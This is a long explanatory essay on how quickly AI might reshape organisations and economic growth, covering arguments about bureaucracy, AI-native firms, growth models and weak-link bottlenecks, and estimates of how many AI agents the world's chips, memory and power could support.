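Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that AGI could simply replace a bureaucracy. They quote a paper in which Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier imagine a "single, vast, AGI system" that completes every task an agency has. This is close to Patel's mega-Sundar and rests on the same belief that organisations fail mainly because orders get lost on the way down. Farrell and Shalizi answer that much of a bureaucracy's work is choosing between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. The Work Projects Administration, an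 American jobs scheme of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. No calculation gives the right balance. Officials at every level reach a tolerable one by adjusting to each other, and a faster or cleverer official faces the same conflict.

Farrell and Shalizi also expect AI to handle unusual cases badly. A human official who meets a case the rules did not foresee can use it to work out what the policy ought to mean, while an algorithm applies the categories from its training, perhaps with great confidence. This difference is greatest for a model whose weights stay fixed. A model with continual learning might revise its categories too, but they think any statistical model will give up some accuracy on rare cases to do well on common ones.

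Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict outcomes, and they think very large changes in the political economy may already be under way. They also say language models do some work well, such as translating between the jargons of the American armed services or gathering facts scattered across an agency's offices.

Their argument is a stronger reason to expect the institution to survive than to expect its staff to keep their jobs. An agency could give tens of thousands of routine posts to AI workers and keep a few hundred officials, who would go on arguing about priorities.

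### Firms that start with AI

If old organisations are the obstacle, new ones could bypass them. Patel's example is a bank staffed by AI from the start. Newman lists other possible pioneers, including start-ups, countries with little regulation, and companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. All of them could take customers from slower rivals.

The history of electrification partly supports this objection. In David's account, the fastest-growing industries had the most opportunity to electrify because they were building new factories anyway. Electrification still took decades, but each new factory needed land, machinery and construction workers, whereas a new translation agency staffed by AI workers could rent everything it needs in an afternoon.

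The essay replies that safety will limit newcomers too. Existing law applies to them, governments can write new rules, customers may prefer a human, and companies fear lawsuits and public anger. A new bank needs a licence and depositors who trust it. Farrell and Shalizi point out that established companies can also use AI to defend their position. Many new firms would sell to other businesses, so their sales would depend on how quickly those businesses' purchasing departments act.

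This argument is convincing for banks, hospitals and airlines, but much less so for translation, basic bookkeeping or advertising copy, where a newcomer often needs no licence and customers can try the service at little risk. In those trades, the normal-technology thesis depends mostly on how long customers take to change their habits, and a much lower price could shorten that time considerably.

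Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their speed limits don't apply to everyone. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with them that the effects on jobs would be slow but was more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in May 2026 that their case on misuse rests on different grounds, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A start-up with willing customers and no regulator is in a similar position.

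### AI as the reorganiser

An AGI that could found companies, as Byrnes imagines, could presumably also redesign existing ones. Newman makes the related point that people have always had to restructure jobs to suit new technology, whereas a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to the job.

The guide replies that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better technical design won't remove them. It gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

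Reorganising a company involves a lot of ordinary knowledge work, such as mapping the old process, moving the records and writing the new instructions. AGI would make that work much faster. But somebody also has to agree to close a depot, renegotiate a contract or take responsibility for a loss. AI can prepare those decisions very well without having the authority to make them. AGI would remove this constraint only if owners and governments handed over the authority along with the work.

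Kapoor and Narayanan predict that most firms won't give AI that much authority, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. They also argue that no firm should. Newman concludes that their case depends on a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and capable enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and on people choosing to stay in charge. That choice would slow change less reliably than a physical limit, because if firms that gave AI more authority began to win, their competitors would feel pressure to do the same.

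The guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better successor. It says the field does not seem close to that. It also avoids treating efficient learning as one missing invention, and the original essay suggests that there may be no single breakthrough that extends in-context learning to every kind of task.

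### What would count against the thesis

The guide acknowledges that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. Its core claim is that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects on society. Hardly anyone would deny that, but it doesn't by itself imply that those effects will take decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how "normal" can describe a future in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI.

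*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about what AI is. But it grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong on the narrower question of whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

They have made some predictions that could prove wrong. They said the world in 2027 will be pretty much like 2025, though they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to the critique, these predictions are already false or soon will be. If that is right, it mainly undermines their belief that people working with AI can stay ahead of AI working alone, and the four stages could still take as long as they expect.

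A test of how quickly organisations adopt AI has to start when AI can do the work, because before then a long delay might only mean that the models were not good enough. Kapoor and Narayanan are developing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to detect when AI agents become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields. They write that their claims about non-technical barriers will come under much greater strain once that happens.

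The test is how long it takes for the amount of human work in a field to fall sharply after AI workers become reliable at it. If they took over most auditing or hospital administration within two or three years, the organisational limits would have turned out to be weak. It would also count heavily against the thesis if new firms run by AI took a large share of a licensed industry that quickly. Rapid change in programming is weaker evidence, because programmers need fewer permissions than almost anyone else. Sign-up figures are weaker still. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but according to the guide, nobody has even begun the hard part, changing how they work, in so short a time.

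## The case that scarce inputs limit growth

Even if every company could reorganise around AI workers overnight, output would still depend on things that nobody can copy, such as land, power stations and the tasks that only a person can do. Economists disagree about how soon these would limit growth, though many of them use much the same equations. Those equations also explain why some people expect growth to explode.

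### Why copied workers could make growth explode

Economists often write an economy's output as

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

K is capital, which includes machines, buildings and computers. L is labour, and A measures how productively the economy uses the two. The exponent a is roughly 0.3 in a rich country. Doubling both K and L doubles output, but doubling K alone raises it by only 23 per cent, because the same number of workers has to use twice as many machines.

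Saving alone cannot keep an economy growing. Suppose each dollar of machines produces 60 cents of output a year, people reinvest 30 per cent of output, and 10 per cent of the machines wear out each year. In the first year, the stock of machines grows by 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8 per cent. But the number of workers stays the same, so each dollar of machines produces less as more machines are added. Once there are 2.3 times as many machines, each dollar of them produces only 33 cents a year, and reinvestment just replaces the machines that wear out.

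Companies can increase the supply of AI workers by buying more chips to run them on, which they can't do with human workers. If AI workers can do whatever people do, owners can divide their investment between machines and AI workers so that K and L grow together and the yield stops falling. If each dollar of machines and AI workers yields 60 cents, growth is 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8 per cent a year, and it continues as long as the inputs are for sale. If the yield doubles to $1.20, growth rises to 26 per cent. This calculation leaves out human labour, whose contribution shrinks as AI workers multiply, and assumes that chips wear out as fast as other equipment.

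### Three routes to explosive growth

Growth in this example is fast but steady because A never changes. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth would probably accelerate, since some AI workers would do research. Their research would improve technology and raise the yield, and the extra output would pay for more AI workers, including more researchers.

Ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which could stop this loop. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, doubling all physical inputs multiplies output by 2^β, and growth accelerates if β plus the returns to research is greater than 1. They use a value of 0.32 for the returns to research, taken from a 2020 study of the American economy by Bloom and colleagues, so β has to be above 0.68. If β is 1, so that doubling the inputs doubles output, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by about a quarter.

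Growth could also be explosive without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu use 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does to calculate that an AI worker as productive as an average American would cost about $15,000. At that price, output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if the economy saved at least 20 per cent of it, as Western countries often have. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost rises to $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely until chips become cheaper. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots.

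Unlike extra people, extra AI workers don't buy anything for themselves. A country with twice the population can produce twice as many of the same houses and meals, but a country that adds AI workers has to find uses for the extra output among the people it already has. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI doesn't speed up research. But they argue that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply its output many times without new inventions.

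Their remaining argument is that AI could cause a one-off jump in output. If AI took over most tasks within a decade and output rose tenfold, growth would average 26 per cent a year for that decade, even if it then returned to normal. They think this is their least robust argument because the same rise could take much longer.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu then judge how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks.

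| Objection | Their main answer | Likelihood that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Lasting restrictions would need worldwide agreement, and the gains from breaking them would be huge | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Use of land and energy could grow at least a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation takes too long | The last tasks are worth the most, so growth is very fast at the end | Unlikely |
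| AI systems don't reliably do what people want | This would leave some tasks to people, but probably too few to matter | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past estimates of output show no consistent bias, and agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | This probably covers only 5 to 10 per cent of tasks | Very unlikely |
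| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics set a limit | The economy is still very far from it | Very unlikely |

If each of the five "unlikely" objections had an independent 15 per cent chance of being right, there would be a 56 per cent chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu think the chances are not independent, because if many AI workers thinking for a long time can get round one bottleneck, they can probably get round others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives, and that any estimate below 20 per cent is unreasonably low. They also cite a 2021 report in which Tom Davidson tentatively put the chance at 30 per cent, given sufficiently advanced AI.

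Their answer on regulation relies partly on history. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and banning the export of machines. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that countries struggle to keep a valuable technology from their rivals, but weaker evidence about domestic rules, because a hospital that illegally used an AI doctor could not openly bill anyone for its work.

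### What other growth models add

The simple equation takes the rate of saving and AI's ability to do the work as given. *GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation, models both. An imaginary planner decides how much to spend on chips, AI research and other equipment to give people as much as possible to consume over time. More spending on AI lets it do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. *GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make very fast expansion expensive, and users can add a fixed input such as land. They can also make investors unsure how much computing power automation needs, which would tend to reduce investment.

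These features make it easier to see which assumption produces a given result. But the simulation leaves out technological progress outside AI, and its list of tasks never changes. A planner who cares about everyone's consumption may also invest quite differently from companies racing each other.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed many models of this kind. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the outcomes range from moderately faster growth to growth rates that rise without limit, and in some models output becomes infinite on a particular date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so some limit missing from those models must take effect first. The outcome depends largely on how easily AI can replace labour and whether it speeds up research as well as production.

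### Weak links

If people still have to do some essential tasks, all these routes become much slower. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, makes this point and treats AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. When machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever machines cannot improve, which economists call the Baumol effect. An economy could therefore automate nearly everything and still grow slowly. But the paper also finds that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research.

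In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones describes the tasks that still need humans as weak links in a chain. For example, computers can invert a matrix, a standard calculation, extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth won't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one.

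Computers offer some evidence for this view. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, point out that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If businesses could easily substitute computing for other inputs, that share would have risen. Economists would expect it to fall if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, because other inputs then become the bottleneck as computing gets cheaper.

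Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour have found elasticities between about 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because the capital-labour estimates also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

### When AI does some tasks for nothing

To see how much a bottleneck matters, suppose output depends on many equally important tasks, and people at first put the same effort into each. Let x be the amount of a task that gets done. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/x across tasks. When x is 1 for every task, output is 1.

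Suppose AI now does a share f of the tasks in unlimited amounts for free. For those tasks 1/x is zero, so they no longer limit output. If the people who used to do them don't move to other tasks, x is still 1 in the rest. The average of 1/x is then 1 − f, so output is 1/(1 − f).

If those people all move to the remaining tasks, the same workforce is spread over fewer tasks, and x rises to 1/(1 − f) in each of them. The average of 1/x falls to (1 − f)², so output is 1/(1 − f)².

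| Share of tasks AI does for nothing | Output if people stay put | Output if people move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The largest numbers rely on the generous assumptions that AI workers use no scarce chips or electricity, and that people are equally good at every task and can change jobs immediately. They also depend on the tasks left to people needing only labour, so that more nurses could treat more patients without more hospitals. Finally, they assume away new tasks and keep the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 even when one task is millions of times more plentiful than another. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI could never supply more than about ten times today's input to any task, output could not rise more than about tenfold even with full automation.

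For any other elasticity σ below 1, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if people stay, and to the power 1/(1 − σ) if they move. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks and everyone moves, output rises by a factor of 27 when σ is 0.3 and more than 2,000 when σ is 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Jones and Tonetti in large part because they assume different values of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu treat one third as a pessimistic value, whereas Jones and Tonetti's main assumption is lower still.

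Jones and Tonetti use the version in which workers don't move to other work. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If AI did all of it in unlimited amounts, output would rise by 2 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by about 1 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3. They also suppose that AI does half of all paid work, roughly the part that can be done remotely on a computer. Wages make up two thirds of output, so this work accounts for one third. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 18 per cent.

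This assumes that displaced workers do no other useful work. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same equation would give 48 per cent. Machines and buildings would then be the main bottleneck. How well displaced workers can change jobs therefore affects growth as well as their own incomes.

If AI took over half of all paid work within ten years and output rose by 18 per cent, annual growth would increase by less than 2 percentage points, but half of the wage bill would disappear. Scarce inputs can therefore keep growth slow even while people whose work isn't scarce lose their wages.

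### Small gains first, large gains late

Most of the gain in the table comes near the end. Suppose AI takes over 1 per cent of the original tasks each year, the elasticity is 0.5, and people move to whatever work remains. Output grows by 2 per cent in the first year and by 4 per cent in the year after the halfway point. Growth first exceeds 30 per cent after 92 years, when only 8 per cent of the tasks are left. If people don't move to the remaining work, growth first exceeds 30 per cent after 96 years. Each task that AI learns frees people for a smaller set of bottlenecks, so it raises output by more than the one before.

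The hundred-year timeline was chosen only for convenience. If AI took over 10 per cent of the tasks each year, output would grow by 23 per cent in the first year. Growth also rises steeply at the end only if AI takes over the last tasks as quickly as the first. If it instead takes over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays at 4 per cent. AI might well take over the hardest tasks slowly, because every earlier model failed at them.

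To measure the past pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each one, a procedure they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines did a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 per cent of the later growth in productivity would not have happened. Growth came mainly from handing tasks to machines, which improved much faster than people did.

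They then simulate two futures, though they say the numbers in this draft may change. If machines keep improving as they have in business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been at the old rate of growth. Growth is almost the same for 75 years whether AI eventually takes over every task or permanently leaves 3 per cent to people, so it would be very hard to tell from growth figures which of these outcomes was coming.

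In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Reaching that point still takes about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020, because weak links hold growth back until nearly all of them are gone.

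Both simulations assume that automation is smooth, so a firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same. The switch itself adds nothing to output, and the gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves. AI workers could break this pattern. If a new model can do a job that no earlier model could, and costs a tenth of a person's wage from the first day, every employer gains as soon as it switches.

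Critics think the historical record is the wrong guide. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey argues that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks because removing them would be very profitable, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model better ideas improve machines at all tasks together. He also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI.

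*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives some support to the idea that automation can outpace its bottlenecks. In its model, machines improve at a task by collecting data on it. When tasks complement one another, machines take over new ones quickly enough to outweigh the Baumol effect. But this result is about capital's growing share of income, so it doesn't show that output would explode.

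Coey also wants Jones and Tonetti's model to include digital workers, whose number would grow with investment. But the model's capital already grows with investment and does tasks that people used to do. Adding digital workers would make a large difference only if they could do the tasks that are hardest for today's machines. AGI could, by definition, do the cognitive ones, but physical work would still be a bottleneck.

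The dispute is also about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13 per cent growth by 2040, somewhat higher than in the March draft. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then because it thinks automation will happen earlier. Conversable Economist sides with Jones in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), but stresses that he fully accepts that AI's abilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to.

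### Acemoglu's low estimate

Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would raise world output by 7 per cent over about ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated a much smaller effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He expected a "nontrivial, but modest" effect on American output over ten years, according to Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*.

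Acemoglu recently said, according to Inc. Russia, that he had assumed AI would be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks making up about 20 per cent of American work by the end of the 2020s. Because electricity and computers had spread slowly, he expected firms to automate only a quarter of this within ten years, or 5 per cent of all work. When a task becomes cheaper, productivity rises by roughly the task's share of the economy times the percentage cost saving. His forecast of 0.55 per cent higher productivity therefore implies a saving of about 11 per cent on the automated tasks.

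The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes how Aghion and the economist Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula. They got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, while Acemoglu's is below 0.1. With estimates this far apart, the formula is of little use until someone measures how many tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each.

Acemoglu has largely kept to his forecast. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that AI would add 1 to 1.5 per cent to output. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* quotes him calling his figure for tasks "no more than a guesstimate". He accepts that models have improved faster than he expected, but sees few easily adopted applications that change how firms produce things.

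The forecast is a poor guide to what AGI would do, because it assumes that AI won't reach that level within the decade. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that such systems will arrive soon. He therefore disagrees with the optimists mostly about timing.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect rapid technical progress and think AI's abilities are already growing explosively, but they doubt that economic growth will soon do the same. They call annual growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable forecast. Even at 5 per cent, output would double in about 14 years. Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 per cent, but Moll and Imas point out that his own company's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme"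 scenario.

### The unknowns that matter most

The elasticity of substitution between tasks affects these results most. Researchers could estimate it by tracking how spending changes when AI makes one task much cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the amount of a task relative to output halves its share of spending, whereas with an elasticity of 1 its share stays the same. A study could compare law firms that adopted AI at different times and record how much their clients then paid for drafting and how much for advice and court work.

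*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) objects that models in which AI perfectly replaces labour need an elasticity of substitution far above anything economists have measured. That is a good reason not to apply such models to today's systems. It is less convincing as a reason not to apply them to AGI, which has no precedent. Existing estimates come from machines that do only some of what people do, so they can't settle how easily AGI could replace labour.

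Physical work is another large unknown. AI workers on their own can't rewire an old house or look after a confused patient through the night, two of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades. Acemoglu also expects factory and construction jobs to take longer to automate, because robots are limited and AI reasons poorly about space and about cause and effect. Erdil and Besiroglu list the cost of capable robots among their open questions. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000 in 2015, but it worked in a factory that engineers had built around it. A better measure would be the full cost of a finished job in an ordinary building, including repairs and human supervision, which researchers could compare with local wages every year.

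Energy and land use could grow a great deal before reaching their limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that cities cover only 1.5 per cent of habitable land. But an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would expand a hundredfold in 18 years, so without large gains in efficiency it would approach the limit on land within a generation.

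Construction time is likely to limit growth sooner. China's economy grew about 10 per cent a year for long periods and about 15 per cent at its fastest. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help an economy double that record. One could test this by measuring how long a new power station or chip factory takes to go from the decision to build it to its first day of operation, and whether AI shortens any stage. If electricity and land made up a rising share of companies' costs, that would be an early sign of a bottleneck.

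To gauge how much regulation limits growth, researchers need to measure the share of all wages paid for work that the law reserves for people. For each such rule, they could also record how many years pass between AI matching people at the work and the law allowing it to do the job. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether these delays become shorter as more money is at stake. There are few historical cases to check, because hardly any technology has been able to raise output tenfold. In the worked example, a law that reserved a tenth of all tasks for people would still let output rise a hundredfold. A law that reserved half of them would limit the rise to fourfold, which means growth of 32 per cent a year if the rise takes five years and 7 per cent if it takes twenty.

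## How many AI workers could be run, and at what cost

In the growth models, investors can buy AI workers much as they buy machines. How many they could buy depends on how many chips exist and how much of a chip each AI worker uses. Early estimates were of how many copies of a model could run on the chips used to train it. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate for GPT-4 of about 300,000 copies, each producing ten words a second. But these estimates don't measure how much work the copies would do.

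### Tokens per working day

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. In October 2025 Epoch AI used tokens to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy:

digital workers = tokens the company's chips produce in a day / tokens one person handles in a working day

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first started from hardware. OpenAI's computing power for running models was equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips in practice reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, which leaves roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter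 more for customers who connect their own software, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

The number of tokens needed to do a person's daily work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI about 80 million digital workers. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used tests by METR, a research group that compares people and AI systems on the same software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

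Combining the two gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative and warns that it holds only for tasks that models can already do. GPT-5 could not have taken over 7 million people's jobs, because most jobs include tasks it could not do. Many of the 19 trillion tokens were also answers to ChatGPT's users, who would have gone without them if OpenAI had switched the chips to office work.

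An older method divides a company's computing power by a guess at how much computing a human brain does, which gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 for an AI worker relies on the same kind of guess.

### Why the newer estimate counts memory

A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarised an Epoch AI estimate for the whole world. The estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside an AI processor, because a shortage of it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The researchers calculated how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027 could equip, then multiplied that by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude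 Code and OpenAI Codex.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could be run using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Memory matters so much because a model stores a record of everything it has read in a session, which saves it from processing the whole text again for every new word. Figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) allow an estimate for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Its record takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of code and notes needs about 4.5 gigabytes. A GB300 rack has 72 chips and 20.7 terabytes of memory. All the agents on the rack can share one 500-gigabyte copy of the weights, but each needs its own record, so the rack can hold about 4,500 of these agents.

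But the agents would be very slow. To write one token for every agent, the chips have to read all the records, which takes 0.036 seconds at the rack's top memory speed. Each agent could therefore write at most 28 tokens a second, and Epoch AI found that real systems reach only about 30 per cent of the top speed. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the minimum users will accept. Operators can raise the speed by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check, but they usually also have to put fewer agents on each rack.

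*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) likewise finds that memory capacity is a main limit on running agents, and that standard models of chip performance leave it out. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, operators can work around this limit by moving part of the record to cheaper, slower memory, if they can fetch it back efficiently.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a test in which a system of eight B300 chips, which are similar to the GB300, ran 384 agent sessions of an efficient open model at once, or 48 per chip. Li and Bye calculate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 1.9 billion agents using the same model. If 48 per chip is typical, that implies about 40 million chips, and the 33 to 171 million frontier agents would average only one to four per chip. Outsiders can't check that average directly because frontier developers don't publish the models'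 size or design.

The figures in *Is a compute crunch coming?* allow a rough check on the total. They suggest that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million tokens a second when running a model like Kimi K2.6 in long sessions, enough for 14 million agents at 35 tokens a second each. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would support about 165 million agents by the end of 2027, near the top of the range for frontier agents. This agreement is only weak evidence for the range, because both estimates come from the same institute and Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than the leading closed models.

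### Working through the night

A week has 168 hours, so an agent that never stops works 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. At that rate, 33 to 171 million frontier agents work as many hours as about 139 to 718 million full-time workers. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers, and the world has roughly 3.5 billion workers in total. Frontier agents could therefore match 4 to 20 per cent of the world's working hours, while 1.9 billion cheaper agents could match the hours of 8 billion people, more than twice the world's workforce.

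The earlier figure of 7 million already includes work done at night, so it doesn't need this multiplication. It is the number of tokens that chips produce in 24 hours divided by the number a person handles in eight hours.

Running AI workers at night is useful only if there is work for them to do. A company that answers customers' calls needs enough AI workers for its busiest hour, and most of them will be idle at three in the morning. Demand for AI already peaks at certain hours, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at those hours and rewarded them for working at other times. Research or software testing can fill the quiet hours more easily, because nobody has to be awake to receive the result.

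An AI worker's speed can matter even more than its hours. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates only 6.8 million digital employees but assumes that each produces code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It expects no such advantage for agents that must click through ordinary desktop software. In one test of such work, the best agent succeeded about as often as people, but other research found that agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

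Operators can also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, but they would finish a project far sooner if its steps had to be done in order.

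The next table applies some allowances to the frontier estimate. The first, that one fifth of computing power serves paying customers, is an assumption Li and Bye use to estimate revenue. The others are invented to show how much they matter.

| Step | Low estimate (millions) | High estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 33 | 171 |
| Full-time workers' hours | 139 | 718 |
| One fifth of chips serve customers | 28 | 144 |
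| Agents are busy half the time | 14 | 72 |
| Half of the work is usable | 7 | 36 |
| Agents work ten times as fast as people | 69 | 359 |

With these allowances, the high estimate ranges from 36 million to 718 million workers, a wider spread than the fivefold uncertainty about the number of agents. Nobody has good measurements of the last three allowances for most office work.

### Chips, power and money

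The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Newer chips have more memory and pass data to each other faster, which helps agents more than the standard measure of computing power shows.

That pace may not last. A Russian news report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says that a GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200, but that Nvidia's next system should improve on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold. It adds that when Epoch AI checked its predictions of chip performance against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly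 than in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, but the supply of processors did not. Memory has since grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

Chips also need electricity. In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equal to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A test described in Artificial Analysis' *All articles* measures how many agents a system can support per megawatt. Suppose a system running a frontier model could support 1,000. Then 100 million agents would need 100 gigawatts, about ten times what the world's AI chips needed in January. If the model were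 ten times as efficient, the same number of agents would need 10 gigawatts, no more than those chips already needed.

Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Even so, chips that leave the factory in late 2027 may sit unused until a data centre is ready. Money could be the tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year and says that speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

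### Falling and rising prices

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the cost of having a software engineer or GPT-5 do an hour's worth of debugging. The engineer might charge $50 to $100. GPT-5 would use 100,000 to 1 million tokens at $10 per million, which comes to $1 to $10. The comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of having a person check the result, but the difference is large enough to cover a good deal of both.

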